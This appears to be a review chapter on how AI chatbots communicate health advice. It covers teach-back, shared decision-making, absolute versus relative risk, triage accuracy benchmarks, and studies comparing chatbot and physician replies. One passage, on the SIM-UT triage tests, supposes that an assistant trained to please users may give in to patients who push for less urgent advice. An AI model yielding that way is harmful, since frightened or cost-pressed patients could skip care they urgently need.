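grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The instruction that misled the man with asthma, "Take two puffs twice a day to prevent attacks", has nine words and 11 syllables, which gives a grade of 2.3. "Take two puffs twice a day, on good days and bad days, to prevent attacks" would have prevented the misunderstanding, but the formula rates it as harder, at 3.6, because it is longer. The formula counts words and syllables and doesn't measure whether a reader might draw the wrong conclusion.

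Experts' judgments of readability are not a reliable substitute for the reading-grade formula. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024), cancer specialists rated replies from three older chatbots and from physicians. They rated all three chatbots' replies as more readable than the physicians', although two of the chatbots had clearly higher reading grades. No patients rated the replies.

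In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 urology patients gave their views after talking to a chatbot that used GPT-4. Most found its information understandable, but they rated urologists higher at answering understandably. These ratings are useful for finding out what patients like, but, like answers to "Does that make sense?", they are a weak measure of understanding, because patients who had misunderstood something could still give the chatbot full marks.

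None of these studies counted how often an assistant asks people to restate its advice, a technique called teach-back. Search summaries can't do this because they don't wait for a reply. In Google's Wayfinding study, 90% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no question, so few of them could have included teach-back. Chatbots that end by offering to explain further leave the user to notice any misunderstanding. Google's AMIE does have a closing step for confirming understanding.

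### Chatbots as teachers

Researchers have been building chatbots that check patients' understanding since at least 2023. *PaniniQA* (2023) gave ChatGPT a patient's hospital discharge instructions and had it judge whether the patient's answer to a question was correct, partly correct or wrong, then respond. In *EHRTutor* (2023), Zhang, Yao and colleagues had an LLM write the questions as well, ask them one by one and finish with a summary. Both systems are closer to a quiz than to teach-back, but they include the important step of responding to the patient's mistakes.

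Developers can also reward a model for being understood. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) trained a small model, with three billion parameters, by rewarding it according to how well simulated patients understood their discharge information. This gives the model credit for what happens later in the conversation, as does scoring a clarifying question by the answers it leads to.

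Fluency is a poor guide to how much patients learn from a chatbot. In *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 18 LLMs explained discharge instructions to simulated patients, who then took a ten-question multiple-choice exam. An automatic judge scored GPT-4o's language and delivery at 3.98, and its patients got 72% of the exam right. Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 3.32, but its patients got 77%. It had covered the content more thoroughly, especially the medicines.

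The most recent test, *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), is larger and closer to teach-back. It uses 320 simulated patients based on real hospital records, who vary in personality, education, health literacy and memory. The researchers told eight LLMs to go through the discharge plan one topic at a time and confirm understanding after each important point. They then removed the clinical details from each simulated patient's instructions, so that it had to rely on the conversation, and asked it six open questions about its diagnosis, treatment and follow-up.

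GPT-5.5 did best, but its patients still scored only 0.72 out of 1. Only about 2 in 10,000 of its statements were harmful and contradicted the patient's notes, and the judge gave it at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity. So a conversation can be accurate and seem clear to an observer while the patient still misses more than a quarter of the content.

Easier language did not ensure better understanding either. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at grade 10.6, the hardest of the eight, yet its patients had the second-highest score, 0.67. MedGemma-27B stayed within the recommended range of grades 6 to 8, and its patients scored 0.50.

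Every model did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. With GPT-5.5, neutral patients scored 0.80 and distrustful ones 0.53. Distrustful patients lost marks mostly because they couldn't restate their diagnosis. A real patient who doubts the diagnosis might be able to repeat it and still ignore the treatment, so a low score may reflect disagreement as much as confusion.

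These scores are weak evidence of how much a real patient would remember. The simulated patients could consult the whole conversation while answering, but real patients have to rely on memory after they leave. No nurses or doctors taught the same patients, so 0.72 may be better or worse than what hospitals usually achieve. Every model was instructed to check understanding, so we can't tell from this test how much the checking helped.

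Trials with real patients could answer these questions, but a brief search in December 2026 found none in which a chatbot did teach-back. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared a teaching chatbot with traditional education, but the trial did not aim to test teach-back. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (2026) discusses how software could transcribe and assess a patient's spoken explanation. It argues that speech recognition which gets 10–15% of words wrong is good enough to judge the meaning. That may be true of most sentences, but mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" could matter a lot when the patient is repeating a dose.

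Assistants therefore seem to lack the habit of checking, and researchers lack evidence of what would happen if they had it.

### Explaining again without impatience

One clear advantage of assistants is that they can explain something as many times as the user wants. A patient who is too embarrassed to ask a doctor the same question a third time can ask a chatbot at midnight and get the answer in simpler words or another language. But this doesn't help patients who mistakenly think they understand, like the man with the brown inhaler, because they don't know they need to ask.

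Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a new inhaler and 30 misunderstand the answer. Ten realise they are confused and ask again, and the chatbot corrects all ten. The other 20 never ask, so the chance to ask again does not help them. Now suppose the chatbot asks everyone how they plan to use the inhaler, and spots four in five of the mistakes in the replies. If half of the 20 reply, it can correct another eight. If only one in ten replies, as happened with the questions in Google's second study, it will correct one or two.

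Spotting the mistakes isn't easy either. In *DischargeBench*, an LLM judge marked patients' answers against the discharge notes, much as a chatbot doing teach-back would have to. Jang and colleagues compared its marks with physicians' on 25 cases, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.82 between two physicians and 0.62 between the judge and physicians. An answer like "morning and night if my chest gets tight" is easy to mark as correct by mistake, because it includes the right times and the right inhaler.

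Users can easily miss a chatbot's request to explain instructions back if it comes at the end of a long reply, just as they can miss a clarifying question there. They may also scroll up and copy the instructions. A separate, short message asking what the person will do on a particular day should get more replies and be harder to answer by copying. It makes sense after instructions that could do harm if someone gets them wrong, such as those for a new medicine.

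## Deciding together and planning for what could go wrong

A patient can fully understand a plan and still not want it. The man with the brown inhaler had little to decide, because using it every day is clearly better for him than using it now and then. Many medical choices are less clear. A tablet may slightly lower a risk but cause side effects, or an operation may relieve pain but require months of recovery, so two sensible people with the same illness can choose differently. In shared decision-making, the clinician explains the evidence about each reasonable option, the patient says what matters to them, and they choose together.

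### Three kinds of talk

To make this easier to teach, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, divided it into three kinds of talk:

- In team talk, the clinician says that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals.
- In option talk, they compare the alternatives, including the harms and benefits of each.
- In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, and they reach a decision that fits the answer.

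The conversation can move back and forth between these, or continue over several visits. Offering support early matters because some patients become anxious when they learn there are options, and fear the doctor will leave them to decide alone. The model also allows for patients who want the information but not the whole responsibility.

It is easy to forget to tell patients that there is a choice. *Shared Decision Making*, the 2012 paper that introduced the model, called the first step "choice talk". When Elwyn and colleagues drafted a revision of the model, one adviser complained that it no longer made clear "that there is a decision to be made", so they restored that point.

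The model is an agreed description of good practice, not a method that trials have shown to work. Elwyn and colleagues consulted 19 experts, 153 members of interested groups and 316 doctors. Only seven of the 153 described themselves as patients.

### What a 30% reduction means

Suppose the younger sister of the woman with the tight chest also sees a doctor after their brother's heart attack. She has no symptoms. The doctor estimates that she has a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and that a daily tablet would cut this to 7%. (The figures are invented.) There are three correct ways to describe the benefit:

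- The relative reduction is (10 − 7) / 10, or 30%.
- The absolute reduction is 10 − 7, or 3 percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is 1 / 0.03, so about 33 people have to take the tablet for ten years to prevent one heart attack.

Of 100 people like her who take the tablet, 90 would have stayed well anyway, 7 have a heart attack despite taking it, and 3 avoid one because of it. "Cuts your risk by 30%" sounds much better than "helps 3 people in 100", and someone who hears only the first may agree to a treatment they would otherwise decline.

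The relative reduction is often similar for different people, so a web page can state it for everyone. The absolute reduction depends on the person's own risk:

| Ten-year risk without the tablet | With the tablet | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.6 points | 167 |
| 10% | 7% | 3 points | 33 |
| 40% | 28% | 12 points | 8 |

An assistant can't determine which row applies to the sister without her age, blood pressure and family history. It could get these by asking or from her medical records.

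Even with the right row, the choice depends on how much the sister would mind taking the tablet. Let *b* be how bad ten years of tablets would be for her, side effects included, as a fraction of how bad a heart attack would be. The tablet prevents 0.03 heart attacks per person, so it is worth taking if *b* is less than 0.03. The sister and a neighbour with the same 10% risk can reasonably make opposite choices. She has just watched her brother recover from a heart attack and may hardly mind a daily tablet. The neighbour already takes eight tablets a day, feels dizzy on some of them, and may mind a ninth a great deal.

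No document contains either woman's value of *b*, so better retrieval can't supply it. Few patients could put a number on it, which is why doctors ask what matters to them and what they would find hardest to live with. Patients also need figures for the harms, but the search summaries described earlier seldom gave complication rates.

### How often doctors share decisions

Researchers measure shared decision-making with a scale called OPTION, on which trained observers score a recorded consultation. *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide* describes the five-item version. Observers give 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort) for each of the following:

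1. saying that options exist and that a decision is needed
2. helping the patient become informed about the options
3. presenting the risks and benefits and checking understanding
4. drawing out the patient's preferences
5. using those preferences in the decision

The total out of 20 is then rescaled to 100.

Family doctors without special training score very low. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making* (Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies that used this scale or an older 12-item version, and the median score for these doctors was 16 out of 100. That is about three points out of 20 on the five-item scale, roughly what a doctor would get for minimal effort on three items and none on the other two. Scores have not clearly risen since the earliest study in 2003. Some of these visits may have involved little to decide, which would make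 the scores misleadingly low.

*Shared decision making and antibiotic benefit-harm conversations* scored 36 consultations about coughs, sore throats and similar infections. Whether to take an antibiotic for these is often a real choice, because the benefit is small and the drugs have side effects. GPs averaged 2.2 out of 4 for listing options, but only 0.3 for saying that a decision was needed and 0.1 for asking how involved the patient wanted to be. Their average was higher, at 3, for saying that the decision might need reviewing later.

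GPs can get better at sharing decisions, at least for a while. Ubbink and colleagues pooled seven before-and-after comparisons and found that training and other aids raised scores by about 12 points without clearly lengthening visits. In the antibiotic study, consultations that used a decision aid scored 38.8 and the others 22.7, though the doctors who used the aid may already have been keener on sharing decisions.

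A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website about one choice. It makes the decision explicit, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which of these matter to them. The evidence for decision aids is unusually strong for research on communication. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the Cochrane organisation, combined 209 randomised trials, which covered 71 decisions and included 107,698 participants.

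Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. They also probably made people 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Decision aids did not change how much people regretted their decisions. Using one during the visit added a minute and a half to it on average.

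These results matter for retrieval-based assistants because a decision aid is a document an assistant can retrieve. A good aid contains the questions a person needs to answer about their values, though it can't contain the answers. An assistant could find a tested aid and go through it with the user step by step. The Cochrane results don't show that an aid improvised by an LLM would work as well, since it might have the wrong figures or leave out an option.

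### Options in a chatbot's reply

Fabi, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, show in detail what a chatbot includes when it recommends treatment. Lymphoedema is a long-lasting swelling, usually of an arm or leg, that often follows cancer treatment. Patients may have a choice between compression with physiotherapy and several kinds of surgery. In December 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o six invented cases and asked 67 doctors, physiotherapists and specialist nurses how far they agreed that each reply met various standards. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), so 5 is neutral.

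| What the reply should do | Average rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Describe the benefits of treatment | 6.8 |
| Say that there is more than one option | 6.8 |
| Describe the risks of treatment | 6.6 |
| Support shared decision-making | 5.3 |
| Describe effects on quality of life | 4.7 |
| Be open about uncertainty | 4.1 |
| Say what happens without treatment | 3.5 |
| Name its sources | 3.2 |
| Show how current its sources are | 2.7 |

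GPT-4o did fairly well on the content of option talk, but the raters were almost neutral on whether it supported a shared decision. Its low score on what happens without treatment matters because doing nothing is usually one of the options, and a treatment's benefit is the difference it makes compared with doing nothing. In the sister's case, 10% is the figure without treatment, and she needs it to tell whether 7% is an improvement.

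Retrieval with links should raise the low scores for sources, but not those for quality of life or shared decisions.

The survey's raters knew that the replies came from ChatGPT, the model is now old, and about half of the raters were trainees recruited as having no experience with the condition. The trainees also gave lower scores than the specialists for information on non-treatment (2.8 against 4.3), so the overall score of 3.5 averages over some disagreement. The most important limit is that each case got only one reply. Nobody can share a decision in one message, so the score of 5.3 measures only how far the text encouraged a shared decision.

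Scoring whole conversations with OPTION would be a better test, and it may soon be cheap. In *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, medical students and doctors practised on an AI patient, and an AI then scored them on the 12-item scale. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters, though the study was small and exploratory. Researchers could use the same method to score an assistant as it talks to a patient. A PubMed search in December 2026 found no study that had done so, but computer scientists often publish elsewhere.

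### Patients who arrive better prepared

Even without sharing the decision itself, an assistant can prepare a patient to take part in it when they see the doctor. The diary study by Cao and colleagues contains good examples of this. Its 25 participants in China wrote 587 entries over four weeks. They had consulted only an LLM in 478 entries, both an LLM and a clinician in 80, and only a clinician in 29.

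Before her surgery, one participant with thyroid cancer asked an LLM about possible operations. It set out the pros and cons of three, and she wrote that this gave her "important reference points for choosing my surgical plan". This is option talk, which she could do at her own pace. Visits to large Chinese hospitals are often very short, so her surgeon might not have had time for it. Cao and colleagues also describe LLMs helping patients prepare to explain their symptoms and condition at a consultation.

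In another, less reassuring entry, a woman had a fever that blood tests hadn't explained. An LLM gave her a long list of possible causes, and she began ruling them out by herself. She recovered without a diagnosis. The list gave her something to do, but a person with an unexplained fever needs someone to decide which causes are dangerous and when to test again.

The participants were not typical patients. Of the 25 participants, 21 were women, their average age was 25, and all had used LLMs for health before. The researchers began with 42 people, lost seven and excluded ten whose diaries were too brief or off the subject, which left those who had most to write about. The study also had no comparison group. The diaries are good evidence that some patients feel better able to take part in decisions, but they can't show whether the LLMs' information was right or whether anyone made a better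 choice. Researchers could test this in a trial with the measures they use for decision aids, such as knowledge, accurate ideas of risk and the match between choices and values.

### Planning for what could go wrong

Even a good decision may rest on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, so doctors end with safety-netting, the advice on what to watch for and where to get help. The doctor who suspects angina might tell the woman with the tight chest:

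"The heart clinic should contact you within a week, so ring me if you haven't heard by next Friday. If the tightness comes on while you're resting, or lasts more than 15 minutes, call an ambulance, even if it isn't very painful."

By contrast, web pages usually end with "Seek medical advice if your symptoms persist or worsen". A mild tightness while she watches television may not seem worse to her than a strong one on the stairs, although it is more dangerous. The doctor's advice specifies the change, a time limit and what to do. It also covers the possibility that the clinic might lose the referral.

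Chatbots do offer safety nets, often several in one reply. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice about when to seek care, one reply to a vague question about dizziness gives self-care advice, conditions for getting urgent care and a request for more information. Each part is sensible, but the reader has to work out which one applies. This may be hard for many people, since 36% of US adults had basic or lower health literacy in a 2006 survey that *CARE-Bench* cites.

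### Sending people to care at the right time

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care and what kind. An assistant can err by under-triaging (advising less urgent care than the person needs) or over-triaging (advising more urgent care than the person needs).

ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product, often seemed either to underestimate or to overestimate how urgently people needed care. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the product under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

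The figure for emergencies is less alarming than it first appears. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that it came from 64 answers to only four cases, each presented in 16 versions. Two cases were about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, the condition the vomiting patient had in the earlier test. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. The study that produced the figure had also required the chatbot to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and had forbidden it to ask questions.

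Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the four cases to six leading models, not including ChatGPT Health, and varied the wording and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

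The replies suggest that the 50% does not confirm the original result. When the patient with ketoacidosis described only symptoms, the models recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two LLM judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often marked this advice as C, care within 24–48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe.

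The scoring left out the safety net. About 60% of the prose replies made going to hospital depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. A real patient could have answered, but the test ended after one message.

But the models don't deserve full credit for these conditions, because a condition protects only someone who reads it and carries out the check. A person with ketoacidosis may be too ill or confused to do either. It would be safer to tell this patient to set off for hospital and check on the way.

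The letter format can also make a model look worse than it is. In a separate asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers. Doctors may also disagree with the answer key. The doctor who reviewed the replies did not think that the asthma patient in the original study, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department.

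Over-triage is the more common mistake in other tests. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 mistakes at all levels of urgency, 97% were over-triage. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 20% right.

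When the chatbots missed an emergency, they often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but recommended care in a day or two because there was no suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the reported confidence.

These chatbots also had an easier job than usual, because they received every relevant fact about a case in a single message. The median message was 564 words long, and few people in a crisis would write one like that. Human clinicians found the cases hard too, and any two of them chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

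Erring on the side of caution seems sensible for an assistant that can't examine anyone, but it can lead people to seek care they don't need. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* found that models with an ordinary prompt always caught the two emergencies in the test, but correctly advised self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was enough. A prompt based on how people recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%, but the share of emergencies caught fell to 98%.

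If 5,000 people asked for advice, and 50 had an emergency and 3,000 needed only self-care, the new prompt would spare about 490 people an unnecessary trip to a doctor and miss one emergency. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wasted trip is compared with a missed emergency, so the builders of an assistant face the same kind of choice as the sister with her tablet. The 2% is also very uncertain because the test had only two emergencies. Too many false alarms may eventually lead to deaths as well, if people learn to ignore the advice.

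Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on Japanese symptom descriptions and found that it persistently under-triaged those with warning signs. Making the model's answers more consistent did not fix this.

Real users may resist urgent advice, which complete written cases don't test. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots with simulated users, includes some who play down their symptoms because they are frightened, can't afford care or don't want to lose a day's pay. They push for a less urgent answer without giving new medical facts. A good doctor would hold firm on the urgency and ask what makes going to hospital difficult, but an assistant trained to please its users may give way. Earlier research cited in *SIM-UT* also suggests that people may be more honest with a machine because they worry less about being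 judged.

### What needs more than a conversation

Better dialogue could fix much of this. An assistant can tell the person that there is a choice, list doing nothing as an option, give absolute risks and ask what matters to them. It can ask about diabetes before suggesting toast for a vomiting patient, and it can replace "if symptoms worsen" with a particular change and a time limit. Most of this needs no new medical knowledge. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed GPT-5.3 Instant to think separately about how serious a condition is and how soon someone must see the patient, it got 90% of their 60 cases right, compared with 74% without the instruction. They ran this only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

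An assistant also can't replace a physical examination or tests, however well it talks. The woman with the tight chest needs a heart tracing, a blood pressure reading and probably further tests. A patient with stomach pain may need someone to press on the belly. An assistant can recognise when a patient needs this kind of care and say so, and it can use readings that people take at home.

Following up is partly an engineering problem. Most chatbots wait for the user to come back, whereas a clinic can book a review or ring someone with a worrying result. Software could easily send a message the next morning to ask, for example, whether vomiting has stopped. Handling a missing reply is harder, because the person may have recovered and lost interest or may be too ill to type. Finding out requires somebody who can telephone, contact a relative or send help.

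Someone also has to be accountable for the plan. A doctor who prescribes the sister's tablet is responsible for checking that it is safe with her other medicines and for changing it if it makes her ill. If the doctor is careless, the sister can complain to a regulator or sue. A chatbot can't take on that responsibility. The company that runs it could accept part of it, but would then need staff to handle the cases that go wrong. Until then, an assistant's safety net has to include a person, and the advice should say who that is and how to reach them tonight.

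## Judging studies that compare written replies

Chatbots often give advice before asking what a doctor would ask. Yet health professionals who compare written replies from chatbots and doctors tend to prefer the chatbots'. Both findings can be true because most of these studies compare single replies, which can't show what the doctor or chatbot would have asked or done next.

### 195 questions from Reddit

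Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these studies with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, published five months after ChatGPT's release. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators check the credentials of users who say they are doctors. The exchanges dated from October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so no doctor could have used it to reply. In December, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session (GPT-3.5) and saved the answer.

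Five health professionals judged the replies, three to each question, for a total of 585 evaluations. They saw each question with its two replies in random order, without names or giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply, then rated each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for empathy.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
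| Average quality (1–5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Average empathy (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 75.0% to 81.8%). One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT's reply included sympathy, instructions for rinsing the eye for 15 minutes, a list of signs that need urgent care and reassurance that blindness was unlikely. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply, though it didn't mention Poison Control.

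The evaluators did not always prefer the reply they scored higher for the quality of its information. For a question about a blow to the head, the physician's list of warning signs scored higher for quality than ChatGPT's reply (4.67 against 4.33), but all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. For a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT's more general advice had the higher quality score, but two of the three preferred the reply from the physician, who suggested that a cough that gets worse at night might be mild asthma.

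Ayers and colleagues proposed only that chatbots could draft replies for clinicians to edit, and they called for randomised trials.

### Doctors answering strangers for free

US privacy rules kept the researchers from giving ChatGPT messages between patients and their own doctors, so they used publicly posted ones. The doctors in those exchanges were volunteers writing to strangers whose records they couldn't see, and nobody knows how hard they were trying. A quarter of their replies were 17 words or fewer.

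There is some evidence that the physicians were in a hurry. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 of the same questions with both replies and had research assistants, who did not know who had written what, score each reply for 13 behaviours from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). ChatGPT's replies scored higher for acknowledging emotion (1.81 against 1.19), signs of listening (2.41 against 1.56) and collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42). The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, at 2.42 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT. A doctor writing to a patient of many years might sound quite different.

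Doctors did much better in a study where answering questions was their job. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 and the same five-point quality scale, but took the doctors' replies from a drug information service at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Staff there draft an answer and a senior physician approves it, which typically takes between 30 minutes and two hours. Three evaluators compared the replies to 70 queries and preferred the doctors' replies for 97% to 100% of them. The doctors' replies were again much shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186, so readers don't automatically prefer the longer reply.

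This test was harder for ChatGPT in other ways too. Clinicians asked the questions, mostly about drug combinations in particular patients, and they wrote in German, while GPT-3.5 was trained mainly on English text. The study therefore can't show how much of the reversal came from the doctors' extra effort.

Other comparisons fall between these extremes. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who did not know the source rated human answers to complex medical questions slightly above an LLM's for reliability and clarity, though overall scores were similar. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians gave a retrieval-based assistant's answers 4.37 out of 5 and other clinicians' answers 3.58. The result of such a study depends partly on which doctors it used, and "doctors" in a headline could mean anyone from a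 volunteer on a phone to a specialist with two hours to spare.

### Judges who were not the patients

The five professionals who rated replies in the Reddit study had all co-written the paper, and none of them had asked the questions. Ruben and colleagues instead showed 1,454 US adults one question and one reply each, and asked them to imagine being the patient. These adults also rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic, at 3.25 against 2.60. The gap of 0.65 points is less than half the 1.50 points found with the professionals, so the second study supports the direction of the first result better than its size.

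Patients gave similar ratings in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, where they judged answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. On a scale where 3 was the ideal length, they gave the physicians' answers 2.4 (a little short) and the LLM's 3.4 (a little long). They also found the LLM's answers more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2).

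Even these patients were reading replies as judges. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals, and in all of them the raters were observers who had not taken part in the exchange. Someone with bleach in their eye has to decide whether to go to hospital now and will know by tomorrow whether the advice was good. A rater doesn't have to act on the advice or live with the result, and may well give more credit for a soothing paragraph that the patient would skip to find out what to do.

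### Guessing the author

Removing the authors' names from replies doesn't conceal who wrote them if one author writes four times as much as the other. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, raised this problem on the day of publication in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. He said length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". He was probably right. Krichevsky and colleagues also removed revealing phrases, then checked whether their evaluators could tell which replies came from ChatGPT. Two of the three identified every one, and the third missed one of 70.

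What matters is whether knowing the author changes the ratings, and Ruben and colleagues tested this directly. They told some people the truth about who had written the reply and others the opposite. The average empathy ratings were:

| | Physician's reply | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Told that a physician wrote it | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| Told that a chatbot wrote it | 2.33 | 3.30 |

Readers rated ChatGPT's text about one point higher than the physician's, regardless of who they were told had written it. They rated text about 0.3 points higher when they believed a physician had written it. Similar readers who recognised ChatGPT's replies despite blinding would therefore have rated them lower, so imperfect blinding can't explain why such readers preferred ChatGPT. It could help explain the result from Hannover, where the evaluators recognised nearly every ChatGPT reply and rated them poorly.

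The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed an attention check, remembered the stated author and summarised the question correctly. Of these, 978 had been told the author was a physician and only 476 that it was a chatbot. If people were excluded from the two groups for different reasons, the groups may no longer be comparable. Five health professionals testing a new technology may also have had different prejudices from the general public.

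The best-liked combination in the table is a chatbot's reply labeled as a physician's, which raises a practical problem for anyone who wants chatbots to draft doctors' messages. Ruben and colleagues think that telling patients about the chatbot is an ethical duty, even though it would reduce the benefit.

### Length

Longer replies have more room for both kindness and information, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicts how compassionate raters find a reply. Ayers and colleagues checked how much length mattered by looking only at the longer physician replies. Evaluators still preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was above the median length, and in 62.0% (54.0% to 69.3%) when it was among the longest quarter.

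The trend suggests that length accounts for part of the preference, but this check can't measure how much. The longest quarter of physicians' replies started at only about 62 words, so many of them were still far shorter than ChatGPT's. The doctors who wrote more may also have taken more care, which would have made their replies better as well as longer.

Limiting the length of the chatbots' replies makes the comparison cleaner. In their study of cancer questions from the same forum, Chen and colleagues told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six cancer specialists then rated the replies.

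| | Average words | Quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

All three chatbots still outscored the physicians. Claude did best but exceeded the word limit by more than 70 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the limit and still had a clear lead, so the advantage doesn't come from length alone. GPT-3.5's lead was smaller than in the Reddit study, however, at 0.25 points instead of 0.87 for quality and 0.74 instead of 1.50 for empathy. The different questions and raters may explain some of that difference.

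Matching the average lengths also doesn't make the two replies in each pair equally long. The physicians' replies varied in length more than five times as much as GPT-3.5's, so the chatbot probably still wrote much more in many pairs. In a smaller study by Soroudi and colleagues, which Howcroft and colleagues include in their review, medical students rated answers about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full-length answers scored higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief ones showed no clear advantage.

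### Pleasant and wrong

The evaluators of the Reddit replies were supposed to consider accuracy as part of quality, but nobody checked it separately. Davenport identified a case where this may have mattered. Someone had swallowed a toothpick, and the physician wrote that after a few hours it had probably reached the intestines. ChatGPT wrote that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. The physician's statement is more accurate, since a toothpick can still do damage further down. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for quality against 3.33 for the physician's. ChatGPT did tell the person to get help if they had abdominal pain.

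When Chen and colleagues had medical accuracy rated separately, GPT-3.5 scored 3.31 and the physicians 3.16, which is not a clear difference. GPT-4 and Claude scored clearly higher, at 3.57 and 3.55. So the model in the Reddit study may have had little or no advantage in accuracy, while later models did. The scores are specialists' impressions, and raters judged some questions outside their own specialty.

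GPT-3.5 looks worse when evaluators search its replies for errors. The most experienced of the three evaluators in Hannover found false information in 55.7% of ChatGPT's replies and 17.1% of the physicians'. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' worst mistakes were omissions, such as not mentioning a risk of bleeding. But the evaluators often disagreed about what counted as an error, and another found false information in only 32.9% of ChatGPT's replies. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

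Patient ratings can't replace expert review. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study by Armbruster and colleagues in which physicians marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, although patients had rated those same answers highly. The human experts in that study gave even more harmful advice than ChatGPT did, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots.

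### When the best reply is a question

The most serious weakness of these studies is that they end after one message. Burns and colleagues, who compared the emotional content of doctors' and chatbots' replies, took 100 questions from a website where patients pay to consult a physician, and kept only the physician's first reply to each. Those replies were "often a series of questions", presumably to take a history before advising. The chatbots rarely asked questions instead of answering. They tended to list possible explanations from most to least likely, with an occasional question among them.

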